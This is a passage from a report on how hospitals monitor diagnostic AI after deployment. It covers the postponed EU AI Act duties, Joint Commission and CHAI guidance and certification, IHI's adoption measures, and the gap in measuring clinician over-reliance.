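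These duties do not include measuring how often clinicians follow right or wrong advice, though a hospital might have to do so if the provider's instructions required it. The six-month minimum for keeping logs is also too short for the monitoring plan, because a hospital that deleted its records at that point could not compare the twelfth month with the first.

The duties also do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which is in force, amended the AI Act in July 2026 to postpone them. According to the law firm CMS, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Much diagnostic AI will therefore probably fall under the later date. CMS attributes the delay to late standards and guidance and to the slow establishment of national authorities.

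The voluntary guidance from the Joint Commission and Coalition for Health AI is more practical. It advises hospitals to test tools regularly, compare their output with known values, assess relevant outcomes, build a dashboard and report errors to managers and vendors. It also recommends checking tools that inform clinical decisions more often than administrative ones. The guidance lists over-reliance as a risk but does not advise hospitals to measure how clinicians respond to the output. The closest item is to assess "confidence in AI tool outputs", but the guidance does not specify whose confidence or how to assess it. A hospital could follow every item and still not know whether its clinicians had learned to tell correct output from incorrect or had stopped checking it.

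IHI comes closer to measuring behaviour. It treats user adoption as one of three areas to monitor, alongside model accuracy and patient outcomes. Adoption includes whether clinicians act on recommendations and whether they develop workarounds. High adoption could still reflect over-reliance, because clinicians who accept every wrong recommendation would count as high adopters. CHAI recommends assessing adoption during the pilot, then auditing the system after wider deployment to decide whether to keep, refine or retire it.

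In mid-2026 the Joint Commission introduced a voluntary certificate based on this work. 24x7 describes it as recognition for hospitals with the governance, safeguards, monitoring and education to use AI responsibly (*Joint Commission Releases Voluntary Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare Certification*). Hackensack Meridian Health, a New Jersey network, announced that it was the first in the country to receive the certificate (*HMH Becomes First Health System to Earn Responsible Use of AI*, 2026). CHAI had already published playbooks in eight areas to help hospitals qualify, and says that more than 100 healthcare organisations contributed (CHAI, 2026).

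Joint Commission officers told Healthcare Dive that certified hospitals need a register of their AI products and a record of changes to them, but that the commission deliberately left other details open so that small hospitals could take part. The commentary *New guidance on responsible use of AI* (2026) also notes that the underlying guidance leaves many details to each organisation. Stricter rules would be hard to write at present. *NIST AI 800-4* (Kahra, Steed and colleagues, 2026), a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes best practices and validated methods for monitoring AI after deployment as still at an early stage.
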